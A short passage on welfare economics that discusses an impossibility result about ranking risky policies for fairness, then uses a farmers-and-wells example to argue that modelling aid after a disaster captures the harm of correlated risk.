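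A planner who wants equal outcomes has to let Bob win on heads if Ann wins on heads, and on tails if Ann wins on tails. What is best for Bob therefore depends on Ann's position, although the choice makes no difference to her. Adler and colleagues reject this kind of dependence. They argue that if it were allowed in general, discovering that Cleopatra had a miserable life could change which policy is best today. They prove that no ranking can satisfy three principles at once: ignoring people whom a choice doesn't affect, always preferring equal outcomes when the total in each state is the same, and being indifferent between plans when everyone faces the same risk and expected welfare is the same. They concede that the first principle is open to dispute.

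The case for ignoring unaffected people is strong for Cleopatra but weaker for neighbours who can help each other. When ten wells fail under plan D, 90 farmers still have water. If welfare could move between farms one for one, those 90 could bring the other ten back to 50 by giving up only about 0.56 points each. When the reservoir fails under plan F, nobody has anything to spare. Suppose farms without water stay dry for a second year, but neighbours can arrange help by then. The expected total shortfall over two years is then 50 points for D and E, and 100 points for F. Once the model includes what happens after a disaster, the expected shortfall can include the harm of everyone falling together without a separate preference about correlation.
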